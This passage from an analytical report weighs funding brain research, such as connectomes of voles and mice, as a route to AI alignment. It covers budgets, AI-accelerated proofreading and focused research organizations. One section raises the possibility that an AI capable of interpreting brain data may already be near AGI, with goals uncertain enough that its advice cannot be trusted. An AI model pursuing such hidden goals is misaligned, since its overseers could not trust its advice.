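Basic neuroscience, which studies how brains work without a particular disease in mind, is much smaller. In the emulation memo, djbinder puts global funding for it at roughly $0.5 billion a year. A footnote there explains that this number comes from Zanichelli and colleagues' report, which gives no source for it, and that Claude thought $2–4 billion more reasonable.

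Official budgets suggest that Claude was right. Half a billion dollars is less than 5% of the NIH's neuroscience grants for 2024. For that to be the world total for basic neuroscience, more than 95% of the NIH's grants would have to be for applied work, and every other funder would have to spend nothing on basic research. If even a fifth of the NIH's neuroscience money goes to basic research, which is only a guess, that is $2.1 billion before counting other countries.

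The correction makes brain research look less neglected, because a $100 million grant would be about 3% of a $3 billion field rather than a fifth of a $0.5 billion one.

### Mapping and recording

The best-documented money for large-scale mapping and recording is the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which has funded more than 1,500 projects since 2013. Its budget has swung wildly:

| Fiscal year | BRAIN Initiative budget |
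|---|---|
| Launch | $100 million |
| 2023 | about $680 million |
| 2024 | $402 million |
| 2025 | $321 million |
| 2026 | $429 million |
| 2027 | $234 million, if Congress only maintains base funding |

The 2024 figure follows from a report in The Transmitter that the 2025 budget would be $81 million lower than the year before.

Much of the swing comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which gave the initiative extra money for ten years on a fixed schedule. In 2025 Congress cut the NIH account that holds this money to the level the act had authorised, which reduced funding for brain research and precision medicine by a combined $280 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The initiative's share of the Cures Act money was $91 million in 2025 and $195 million in 2026 (The Transmitter, *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*, 2026). So neither the cut in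 2025 nor the 33% rise in 2026 is strong evidence of how highly Congress values brain research.

The Cures Act money ended with fiscal 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations are asking for $468 million in regular funding to fill the gap. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary*, the House's bill for 2027 contains no direct Cures Act money. The House committee did reject the president's proposal to cut the NIH's overall budget by more than 10%, but by June the Senate had postponed its own bills indefinitely, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

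Wiring maps get only a small part of the BRAIN Initiative's money. If the $150 million for the 11 BRAIN CONNECTS projects covers five years, it comes to $30 million a year, or 7% of the 2026 budget. IFP's five-year programme would also cost $30 million a year, roughly doubling this spending. The Cures Act money that disappears in 2027 is $195 million, more than IFP's programme would cost over all five years.

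Private funders matter more here than in neuroscience as a whole. Astera's programme of more than $600 million over ten years averages over $60 million a year, about a quarter of the BRAIN Initiative's base funding. Wellcome is interested in connectomes too, but as a medical funder. The 33 neuroscientists surveyed for The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) got about 60% of their funding from governments. The sample is very small, but it suggests that philanthropists would struggle to make up for a large cut in government funding.

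### Adding up the work chosen for safety

There is no official figure for spending on safety-motivated neuroscience, so a funder has to estimate it from the organisations known to pay for it. The Foresight Institute lists ten past projects in this area, at places including MIT, University College London and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, but doesn't give amounts. The emulation memo puts spending on brain emulation in the "low tens of millions" of dollars a year. Only some of this counts as safety-motivated, because people also want emulations for basic science and for testing medical treatments. Astera is a borderline case, since safety is only one of its reasons for studying brains.

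The table adds these up in three ways, assuming Foresight's projects cost $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000 each and all fall in one year. For emulation, it counts a fifth of $10 million, half of $20 million, or all of $30 million.

| Source of money | Strict count | Middle count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight's ten projects | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Brain emulation | $2 million | $10 million | $30 million |
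| Astera's neuroscience programme | – | – | $60 million |
| Total per year | $3 million | $12 million | $93 million |

The sum leaves out AE Studio's own research and the Amaranth Foundation, which backed Mineault and colleagues' roadmap. Adding $10 million for each would raise the middle count to $32 million. Some of Foresight's projects may be emulation research, in which case the table counts them twice. Whether Astera belongs in the sum matters more than any of this, and that depends on its motives.

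IFP's programme would make the field much less neglected. On the middle count, it would more than triple the field's budget, from $12 million to $42 million a year. According to the logarithmic formula, an extra dollar would then be worth less than a third of what it is worth now.

### Compared with AI

djbinder estimates that the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development. AI companies don't generally publish how much of their share goes to safety. If 1% of the total did, which is an invented figure, safety research would get $1–2 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the middle count for safety-motivated neuroscience.

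The 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, a single branch of AI safety, drew over 600 people, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They estimate that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even when it includes people doing related work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

If the estimate of a hundredfold funding gap is right, an extra dollar does more good in safety-motivated neuroscience than in AI safety as long as doubling the neuroscience budget would do more than a hundredth as much good as doubling the AI safety budget. This is the best argument for calling the field neglected, because that condition is easy to meet. A funder might accept that brain research will probably come too late, and probably wouldn't help even if it came in time, and still think it meets the condition.

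The formula breaks down for very small budgets, though. It implies that the first dollar is infinitely valuable, but the first $1 million towards a $100 million map of a mouse brain might buy a few microscopes and no map. The formula suits work that is useful in small pieces, such as testing invented social drives in simulated agents, which small grants can pay for now. A brain map needs somebody to commit most of the money, so the lack of other funders makes the project riskier for the first one.

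### Would medical funders pay anyway?

A map of a vole's hypothalamus is just as useful to AI developers if a medical charity pays for it, so *S* should include everyone who might produce the same result for any reason. For whole-brain maps, that includes the NIH and Wellcome, which makes the case that such maps are neglected much weaker.

The NIH's plans only partly overlap with safety-motivated neuroscience. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) sets goals for the next ten years, including treatments that adjust particular brain circuits and a shared database that connects wiring maps with cell types and behaviour. It also proposes a programme linking neuroscience and AI, which would start with small exploratory grants and later scale up what works "with a deliberate focus on health applications". The plan calls for responsible, unbiased AI, but its goals don't include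 learning how brains produce care for others.

The NIH is likely to keep paying for brain maps and tools, so a safety funder who pays for them would mostly make them available sooner. Suppose the ten-year BRAIN CONNECTS programme would lead to a mouse connectome in 2037, and safety money could produce one in 2030. The safety money would then make a difference only if AI developers needed the map during those seven years.

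Byrnes argues that researchers skip the circuits he cares about unless a disease is involved. Some evidence supports this. The count of cell types in the human hypothalamus came from a diabetes centre, and the study that silenced *Brs3* neurons was about weight gain. But taken literally, his claim is too strong. Dulac's laboratory found a circuit for loneliness in mice, and conditions such as autism give medical funders a reason to study social behaviour. The BRAIN Initiative also describes its first decade as "disease-agnostic", although that refers to its technology, not to the circuits people chose to study with it.

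Medical funders have the least reason to study ordinary kindness in healthy animals, which is roughly what Byrnes most wants explained. Safety funding therefore probably makes more difference by paying laboratories to follow up on social circuits than by paying for the map those laboratories use.

Recent events make government funding for the maps less certain. The Transmitter's *Funding and policy* reports that connectome teams at several sites lost federal money because of the cuts to Harvard, which leads the mouse hippocampus map. The White House also proposed cutting the whole NIH budget by 40% in 2026. Congress instead raised the agency's base budget by $415 million to $47.2 billion, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). But a funder who wants a map by 2030 can't count on Congress rejecting such cuts every year.

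### A shortage of people, or of jobs for them

Extra money helps only if there are people to fund. Zanichelli and colleagues think their field is so small that one person joining or leaving can change its direction, and djbinder doubts that the field could absorb a billion dollars quickly.

The estimates for money and people don't fit together well. If 500 people share $10–30 million a year, each gets between $20,000 and $60,000, which has to cover equipment as well as salary. Either there are far fewer than 500 people, or ordinary neuroscience grants pay for a lot of their work. The second seems more likely, and it would mean that cuts to government funding also shrink the small field that safety funders care about.

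In the short run, those cuts may make hiring easier. Mesa (2025), in *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025*, compared that year's new grants with the average for the previous nine years. The NIH had spent nearly its whole budget, but had started paying for several years of some grants up front, which left less for new ones. Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, told Mesa that one of his proposals had a score that would surely have won funding in earlier years. Clara Zundel, a postdoctoral researcher at Wayne State University, told Hamilton that she wasn't sure she could find a steady job.

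A philanthropist could probably hire good experimenters this year who wouldn't have been available in 2023. This won't last, because people who leave science rarely wait for the next grant. Jennifer Troyer, a former NIH official, told The Transmitter that laboratories and funding agencies had already lost so many people that the work would be hard to do even if budgets recovered.

Far fewer people understand both the hypothalamus and AI training well enough to choose which circuits to study. By Byrnes's account, most neuroscientists skilled in AI work on the cortex. A funder can pay some of them to switch, but they will need time to learn a different part of the brain, and a funder who expects advanced AI soon has little time to wait.

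### What AE Studio's change of course shows

Funders may also have kept the field small because they expect its results to come too late. If so, the small budget is a sign that *k* is low.

AE Studio, a consulting company of about 150 programmers, designers and engineers, moved from brain-computer interfaces to alignment research as its AI timelines shortened. It is a useful test of how neglected this work is because it looks for neglected ideas. Most people considered its interest in brain-computer interfaces eccentric when it started in 2016.

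AE Studio's change of course supports the timing objection, especially since the company had spent years building expertise in brain-computer interfaces and had good reason to stay with them. Schons also has similar doubts about emulation.

However, AE Studio continued to draw on brain research. Its list of ten neglected approaches to alignment begins with reverse-engineering prosociality, which means studying how brains produce empathy, humility and self-control and using the results to build AI. The company was already trying to turn several theories from brain science into training methods for language models and reinforcement learning agents. One is attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. Another is "self-other overlap", the idea that a mind represents other people partly as it represents itself.

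These projects need no new recordings or wiring maps. AE Studio regards the published research on human social behaviour as a largely untapped source of ideas, though existing theories are imperfect. It doesn't expect AGI to mimic the human brain, so unlike Byrnes's plan, this work doesn't depend on AI becoming more brain-like.

AE Studio attributes the neglect to researchers' assumptions and training, not to timing. It suspects that alignment researchers wrongly assume that anyone who borrows from neuroscience must want to copy the brain's social behaviour wholesale, or must think neuroscientists already understand that behaviour perfectly. It adds that most alignment researchers trained in mathematics and computer science and may not know the latest cognitive science. If this is right, the low spending is partly an oversight, and correcting it could be a good use of a funder's money. AE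 Studio has an interest in saying so, since it was recruiting for this kind of work.

The company also argues for variety. If the leading approaches to alignment are all stuck near the same mediocre solutions, funding many neglected ideas is more likely to turn up a better one. This is a good reason to fund small brain research projects, especially ones that will clearly succeed or fail within a year or two. It is a much weaker reason to spend $150 million on a single programme, because the same money could pay for 150 projects at $1 million each.

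Three ideas on AE Studio's list would still use brain-computer interfaces. One is to have advanced AI speed up the development of interfaces that make alignment researchers more capable. Another is to map human values from brain activity, and the third is to train AI on neural signals instead of thumbs-up clicks. AE Studio points out that this last idea would be practical only if the better reward signal justified the cost of recording brain activity.

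## Whether AI that speeds up neuroscience favours funding it now or later

One of AE Studio's ideas is to have advanced AI speed up work on brain-computer interfaces. If AI can do that, it can probably speed up the rest of neuroscience too. Dario Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). The researchers at MIT FutureTech are ambivalent about claims of this size, but agree that AI will speed up research.

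A funder who accepts even a weak version of this prediction could draw either of two opposite conclusions:

1. Fund brain research now. The timing objection assumes that neuroscience will keep its old pace. If AI makes it ten times faster, a 20-year project takes two years and the results arrive in time.
2. Wait. If AI makes the work ten times cheaper by 2030, $100 million spent today buys only what $10 million will buy then.

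So far, AI has shortened some steps of brain projects enormously and others hardly at all. This difference is missing from both arguments, which assume a single speed-up factor for all of neuroscience.

### Tracing and proofreading

AI has helped most with tracing neurons and correcting errors in the tracing. Google's researchers have twice cut the error rate about tenfold. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) reports the first cut, made that year, and says interpreting the images was already a bigger bottleneck than taking them.

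The second time was in 2025, with PATHFINDER. The software first identifies fragments of neurons, then lists possible ways to join them. A separate network, which processes a larger region of tissue, scores how plausible each resulting shape is. This network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it can reject many bad joins that a proofreader would otherwise have to catch.

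The developers tested PATHFINDER on every axon in a piece of mouse cortex. According to *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, the software made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best. The gain in proofreading speed is at most 84-fold, "relative to prior estimates" for a whole mouse brain. Asimov Press gives the new speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, or a cube roughly 40 micrometres wide.

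At that speed, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,600 years of full-time work. Wellcome's estimate was 100,000 years, so PATHFINDER would cut the work about 28-fold. The 84-fold figure must be based on an estimate of around 300,000 years. The remaining work would cost about $75 million at $10 an hour, and $250 million or more at the pay implied by Wellcome's estimate.

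At this scale, even small improvements save a lot of work. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) describe a network that learned from 1,795 mouse axons to generate fragments that experts couldn't tell from real ones. When these fragments made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, it made 4.4% fewer errors, which would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. But human checking was still the slowest part of the job, and the two researchers considered whole mammalian brains "far out of reach".

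Software is also learning to make the corrections itself. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) trained a single network on more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders working on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains. The network matched human accuracy at repairing neurons that earlier software had split, and at spotting places where different neurons had been merged. Spotting these mergers is easier than repairing them, so proofreading is not yet fully automated. The network's confidence estimates were reliable on familiar kinds of tissue, so people could check only the doubtful cases. They were less reliable on unfamiliar tissue, which is a problem for anyone who wants to map the brains of voles and mole-rats.

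How much human work remains also depends on how complete the map has to be. Correcting every error would be intractable, according to *Autoproof* (2025), so proofreaders usually aim to connect a certain share of the synapses to identifiable neurons.

### Analysis and modelling

AI can already do much of the reading and data analysis. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that reviewed papers, refined hypotheses and interpreted data in hours, work that takes a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness. A similar system could probably now make a cheap first pass through the tracing studies that Byrnes relies on.

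In *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman expect AI to interpret the maps as well. They argue that evolution has left brains with so many accidental tweaks that people will struggle to find simple explanations for them. They would instead judge understanding by the ability to simulate a circuit's activity, predict what happens if someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generate artificial wiring maps that resemble real ones.

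This standard suits AI better than it suits alignment. A network that predicts what a vole will do next may be as hard to interpret as the vole's brain, whereas Byrnes wants rules short enough to write into a reward function. An accurate simulation would still help, because researchers could silence each group of cells in software and then test only the most interesting cases in live animals.

Prediction has the advantage that anyone can score it. ZAPBench tests how well models predict the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. According to Asimov Press, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the fish during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope so that models could eventually use its wiring too. This took hundreds of attempts, and the dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

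Work on worms suggests that data limits these models more than computing does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks that were trained on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. For one type of network, each doubling of the data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

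Better AI might need recordings from fewer worms, but researchers would still have to make them. If each recording lasts 16 minutes, as in one large study, 8,400 recordings would take about 2,200 hours of microscope time. A few laboratories could probably do that in a year.

### Laboratory work

AI has changed laboratory work much less. One way of expanding tissue for a light microscope takes four or five days from fixing the tissue to imaging it, because gels have to set and chemicals have to soak in. Breeding is slower. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks, and its young need at least six more to mature, so breeding a genetic line over four generations takes most of a year. Some behavioural experiments also have a minimum length, such as a month for testing whether a vole still prefers its mate after that time.

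There are exceptions. Harvard reports that researchers used AI to scan brain microanatomy seven times faster. With the same speedup, the twenty electron microscopes that would need four years to image a mouse brain could do it in about seven months. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the LICONN team trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from tissue structure alone, which could save some rounds of staining.

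AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can compare past results with proposed explanations on a scale no person could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. This could help a lot in the search for social circuits, where the main difficulty is knowing which hundred of several thousand cell groups to study.

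Surveys suggest the overall effect on science is still modest. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. That would make someone who works 45 hours a week about 18% faster. The scientists also reported a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

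AI isn't helping as much in the laboratory as in other parts of research, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). Codreanu, interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), said that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use.

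The growing backlog of untested ideas is an argument for funding laboratories now. If AI produces more ideas than anyone can test, each extra laboratory has better ideas to choose from, unless the new ideas are mostly bad.

Research can go faster when it doesn't need a laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, and a computer-checkable version of the proof was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. An AI system might come up with the correct theory of how voles bond just as quickly, but nobody could confirm it by the next day, because someone would first have to breed the voles, operate on them and watch what they did.

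### What happens when proofreading gets a hundred times cheaper

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a job improves when only part of it does. If a share *p* of the cost becomes *s* times cheaper, the whole job becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If proofreading is 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome, making proofreading a hundred times cheaper would cut the total by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17. Everything else would then be 84% of the cost, up from 5%. Even free proofreading would make the connectome only 20 times cheaper.

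The table applies this to the upper end of Wellcome's estimate, as adapted by Payne.

| Item | Original cost | Proofreading 100 times cheaper | Aligning and tracing also 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million | $800 million | $80 million |
| Proofreading | $21 billion | $210 million | $210 million |
| Total | $22.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $590 million |

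After proofreading becomes cheap, most of the remaining cost is computing. Once computing becomes cheaper too, imaging makes up just over half, and further progress in AI saves little unless it also makes the laboratory work cheaper. The total saving depends on how much proofreading cost to begin with. At the lower end of Wellcome's estimate, $7 billion, making proofreading a hundred times cheaper reduces the total only about sevenfold. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading, and still expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

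The project's duration falls much less than its cost. In Payne's version of the estimate, imaging takes five years, aligning and tracing take two, and proofreading takes 7 to 15. If proofreading takes ten years and each stage starts only when the previous one ends, the project lasts 17 years. Making proofreading a hundred times faster cuts this to about seven years, so the project becomes 17 times cheaper but only 2.4 times as fast.

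The difference arises because money could already shorten the proofreading. Thousands of people can correct different neurons at the same time, but extra people can't make a gel set faster. A funder could shorten the imaging by buying more microscopes, and tracing can start before imaging ends, so seven years isn't a hard minimum. But the experiments that follow the map would be harder to shorten. If one group of cells takes three years to study, including a year of analysis and writing, an AI system that did the analysis and writing instantly would still leave two years of work.

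### What to pay for now

Once a funder separates the steps, the two original arguments conflict much less. Suppose a project needs four years of laboratory work followed by four years of analysis, and that four years from now AI will make analysis ten times faster. The project finishes in 4.4 years if the laboratory work starts now, and in 8.4 years if the funder waits four years to start. Starting now therefore saves four years, though there is no point in hiring the analysts before the laboratory work is done.

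Cost matters too. Suppose waiting a year makes some piece of work cheaper by a fraction *g*, but lowers the chance that it arrives in time by a fraction *h*. The same money then buys 1/(1 − *g*) times as much work, with (1 − *h*) times the chance of being useful. So waiting is better when

*g* > *h*.

The labour needed to proofread a mouse brain fell by roughly 80% a year, from 100,000 person-years in Wellcome's 2023 estimate to about 3,600 with PATHFINDER in 2025. Hardly anyone's AI timelines are short enough to give an *h* of 80%, so paying thousands of people to proofread a mouse brain today would be a mistake. But if animal work gets 5% cheaper each year and a year's delay removes a tenth of the chance of success, a funder should pay for it now.

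The best things to fund early are therefore those that later AI will need but can't produce itself, such as recordings from deep in the brains of voles, careful measurements of their behaviour, new genetic lines and better microscopes. Trained people are also worth funding early. Schons points out that much of the necessary skill comes from years or decades of hands-on practice, so a funder who waits until 2030 may find nobody experienced to hire.

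Some of the most useful data may already exist. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that probably less than 5% of existing neuroscience data is publicly available, and computational neuroscientists said a lack of consistent, clean datasets was one of the main things holding back their models. Paying laboratories to clean and release old recordings would be cheap and need no new animals.

Collecting new data early risks collecting the wrong data. Poor images are a main cause of tracing errors, and the PATHFINDER team achieved its gains on good images. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading difficult axons was about five times as efficient in a recent sample of mouse hippocampus as in earlier work. A similar improvement in the cortex could cut the cost of proofreading one axon from $400 to about $80. Schons also warns that an accurate model may need hundreds of molecular labels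 instead of a few. If so, anyone who maps five whole brains with today's labels may have to map them again.

It would be safer to start, much as Wellcome recommended, with small samples that have plenty of labels and the activity recordings that AI will probably need most. A funder should also fund some interpretation now, because deciding what is worth recording requires a theory.

A funder who prefers to wait can spend some of the money on artificial networks and keep the rest. Deciding in advance what should end the wait would help. One possible trigger is software that can proofread a full cubic millimetre of brain from a species it was not trained on, with only occasional human checks.

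### The helper may be the problem

AI can speed up safety research only if it becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. A system that could use a wiring map of the vole brain to work out how voles come to care about their mates, and then turn the answer into a good reward function, might already be close to AGI. Its developers would have chosen its reward function before it could help with that choice. They would also have reason to distrust its advice, since uncertainty about such a system's goals is why the research is needed.

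The usual reply is that AI will help earlier, because it becomes good at some parts of science well before it is good at all of them. Current systems support this. PATHFINDER only traces neurons, so nobody needs to align it. Co-Scientist and Robin already save weeks of reading and analysis, and researchers can check what they produce. OpenAI's models proved a famous conjecture before they could run a laboratory.

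This reply works well for tracing and fairly well for data analysis. It is weakest for explaining where motives come from, which is the step a funder who collects data now would leave to later AI. But researchers could test an AI system's explanation. If the explanation is that a certain group of cells makes a vole care about its mate, they can silence those cells and see whether the vole loses interest. The test requires live animals, though, so it takes time that AI can't eliminate.

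AI also speeds up the alternatives to brain research. The experiment on 144 copies of o3 needed no gels, surgery or breeding, and by Amdahl's law AI can give a much larger speedup to a project that involves almost no laboratory work. The same applies to AI development. If neuroscience becomes twice as fast but the time to AGI is also halved, a brain project is no more likely to be finished before AGI arrives.

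Anyone who still wants to fund brain research has a reason to collect the data early. There may be only a year or two in which AI is good enough to interpret a vole's brain but not yet too dangerous to use. Breeding the voles, recording their neurons and mapping their wiring would take longer than that, so the data would have to be ready before that period began.

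## Whether focused organizations and big science can speed up brain research

A funder who wants brain data ready before AI can interpret it must decide who should collect it. University laboratories do most brain research, but they are slow at building tools and large datasets. Their grants usually last only a few years, and few can afford professional engineers. Students and postdoctoral researchers need papers to get their next job, and spending three years making a microscope reliable enough for other laboratories to use rarely leads to a good paper.

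According to the Federation of American Scientists, academic incentives discourage large, multidisciplinary teams, especially on projects that may not produce publishable results. Companies avoid the same projects because they can't profit from a public good. IFP adds that a professor can't keep dozens of engineers on one goal for five years without conflicting with tenure deadlines and grant cycles.

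Universities still invent important tools, such as the light-microscope method LICONN. But scaling LICONN from a tiny piece of tissue to a whole brain is mostly engineering.

### What a focused research organization is

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit that hires a full-time team to build one scientific tool or dataset and then winds down. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a summary of a 2022 article in *Nature*, gives a typical budget of $20–100 million over about five years. The team works towards milestones fixed in advance, such as making a measurement ten times sharper or collecting a set amount of data.

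| Type of organisation | Example | Who does the work | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| University consortium | Harvard-led map of mouse hippocampus | Laboratories that also have other projects | When the grant runs out |
| Government programme | BRAIN Initiative | Many separate grant holders | When the government stops paying |
| Permanent institute | Allen Institute | Its own staff | No set date |
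| Start-up | Eon Systems | Its own staff, with investors to repay | When it fails or someone buys it, if ever |
| FRO | E11 Bio | Full-time staff hired for one project | After about five years |

In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick call permanent research centres indispensable but think they are not ideally equipped to assemble a new team quickly when someone notices a missing tool. They founded Convergent Research in 2021 to set up focused research organizations (FROs). In Britain, The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* recommends FROs to fill the gap between academic science and venture-backed start-ups.

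The closing date keeps people focused, but it also means that an FRO that makes brain maps would wind down just as other researchers began using them. The people who knew why a particular patch of tissue looked odd would be leaving for other jobs.

### The plan for five brains

IFP's proposal, which Marblestone and Payne call the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, is for an FRO with a $150 million budget, one and a half times the top of the usual range. About $50 million would go to microscopes, robots and data storage, and $100 million to staff, supplies and computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would oversee the initiative through "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts.

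The organisation would cut each brain into thick slabs, label the neurons with protein barcodes and photograph them with light microscopes. Software would trace the neurons, and a smaller group would check the results with electron microscopes. The five brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies.

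| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install the microscopes and release a pilot volume of about 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | Finish the male mouse, with cell types and major neurotransmitters labelled |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer for AI labs |
| 4 | Add three more species and hold a public event to search for steering circuits |
| 5 | Finish the datasets and open the facility to outside users who cover their costs |

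The second year looks the hardest because it requires going from 10 cubic millimetres to a whole mouse brain of 500. That is a fiftyfold increase, while Payne's plan for E11 Bio aims for tenfold a year. The milestones also don't include a separate date for the female mouse.

The money may not arrive fast enough either. IFP asks Congress for $30 million a year, so the organisation would receive $60 million by the end of the second year. If it had bought all its equipment by then, only $10 million would be left for two years of staff, supplies and computing. It could buy some equipment later, but it needs to image its first whole brain in the second year. Congress would also have to approve the money every year, which would expose the project to budget swings like the BRAIN Initiative's.

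The total budget is also tight. If the first mouse costs $100 million, a sensible optimistic guess, the other four brains can average at most $12.5 million each. Payne thinks later brains might cost as little as $10 million, so this isn't impossible, but it leaves almost no room for setbacks.

By late 2026 the initiative apparently still had no funding. IFP lists it among projects that "need people to build them" and names no funder. The NSF has a new programme for independent teams, called Tech Labs, and planned to choose the first teams in the first half of 2026, according to AIP, which covers science policy. A related proposal for "X-Labs", which IFP cites as a model, would give each organisation $10–50 million a year for seven years. The brain maps need $30 million a year, which is within that range. But the NSF wants Tech Labs to go beyond papers and datasets and develop technology that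 private investors will pay to expand. The microscopes might fit that aim, but a free wiring map of a vole doesn't fit it well.

Marblestone and Payne both have a stake in the FRO model. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, Payne runs one of its FROs, E11 Bio, and their proposal calls for a "sibling" of E11 Bio to do the mapping. They disclose all this. Their claim that a dedicated organisation is "the only realistic path forward" is too strong. Universities and permanent institutes, often working together, made the large wiring maps of flies and mouse cortex, and no FRO has yet produced a map on that scale.

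### How earlier projects turned out

| Project | Years | Budget | Promised | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | The human genome in 15 years for $3 billion | About 92% of it, two years early |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | About €600 million | Shared digital infrastructure and, early on, a simulated human brain | The infrastructure |
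| MICrONS | About seven years, with main results in 2025 | About $100 million | A map of a cubic millimetre of cortex and better machine learning | The map, mostly not proofread |
| Allen Institute | Since 2003 | $100 million at first, $300 million more in 2012 | A gene atlas of the mouse brain, then an explanation of how its visual cortex works | The atlas in 2006, then many large datasets |
| E11 Bio | Since about 2022 | – | A mouse connectome by December 2029 | A barcoding method and a pilot study |

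The Human Genome Project is IFP's main precedent. IFP argues that it succeeded because a consortium set clear milestones, bought industrial quantities of sequencing machines and released its results, not because biologists had suddenly become more insightful. This is accurate for the last few years of the project. But preparing rough maps and improving the machines took most of the 1990s, and most of the sequencing happened after 1998, when a private company, Celera, announced that it would compete. IFP's plan leaves one year for preparation. The genome project's consortium was also made up of universities, government laboratories and a British charity's institute, so its success is evidence for clear milestones and plenty of equipment, not for FROs in particular.

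A genome is also an unusually good target for a large organisation. Everyone agreed on what counted as a finished sequence, and the work could be split among centres that didn't have to agree on how genes work. A wiring map of the brain has some of these advantages, but an explanation of why voles bond has neither.

The Human Brain Project went much worse. The European Commission launched it in 2013, after the neuroscientist Henry Markram had spent years promoting the idea of simulating a human brain. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project, which had replaced its leadership by 2015. *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project* (Mahfoud, 2026) describes a conflict between the project's grand ambitions and a field in which people want to study the brain in many different ways. Mahfoud, a sociologist, followed the project from 2014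 to 2023 and spent six months in Markram's laboratory.

Better management might have avoided the boycott, but it wouldn't have produced a simulated human brain, because nobody had the brain's wiring map or the rules for how its connections change, and nobody has them now. The project did leave research infrastructure that scientists can use, which is roughly what a well-run organisation can deliver when the science isn't ready.

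MICrONS is the closest precedent for IFP's plan. In 1979 Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, said it was impossible to make an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS came close by dividing the work among three institutions. Baylor College of Medicine recorded neurons firing in the living mouse, the Allen Institute cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them, and Princeton reconstructed the neurons, according to Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue*. David Markowitz, who coordinated the work for the intelligence agency that started it, says the result validates "our focused research approach". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the project did produce the map.

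It also seems to have made later maps cheaper. MICrONS cost about $100 million for one cubic millimetre, while the Harvard-led hippocampus project has a budget of $2–3 million per cubic millimetre. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the MICrONS money also paid for recordings and machine-learning research, and the hippocampus map isn't finished.

The intelligence agency also wanted to improve machine learning, but the map has had no obvious effect on the leading AI systems. This matters to a safety funder, who would be funding much the same plan, to map the brain first and then use the map to build better AI.

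The Allen Institute's record shows a similar difference between producing data and explaining it. The institute finished its gene atlas in about three years. In 2012 it began a ten-year effort to understand the mouse's visual cortex. That effort produced catalogues of cell types, standardised recordings and a large part of MICrONS, all of which other laboratories rely on. But even with a decade of steady funding and professional engineers, it didn't produce an agreed explanation of how the visual cortex works, and neuroscientists have studied that region far more than the circuits behind compassion.

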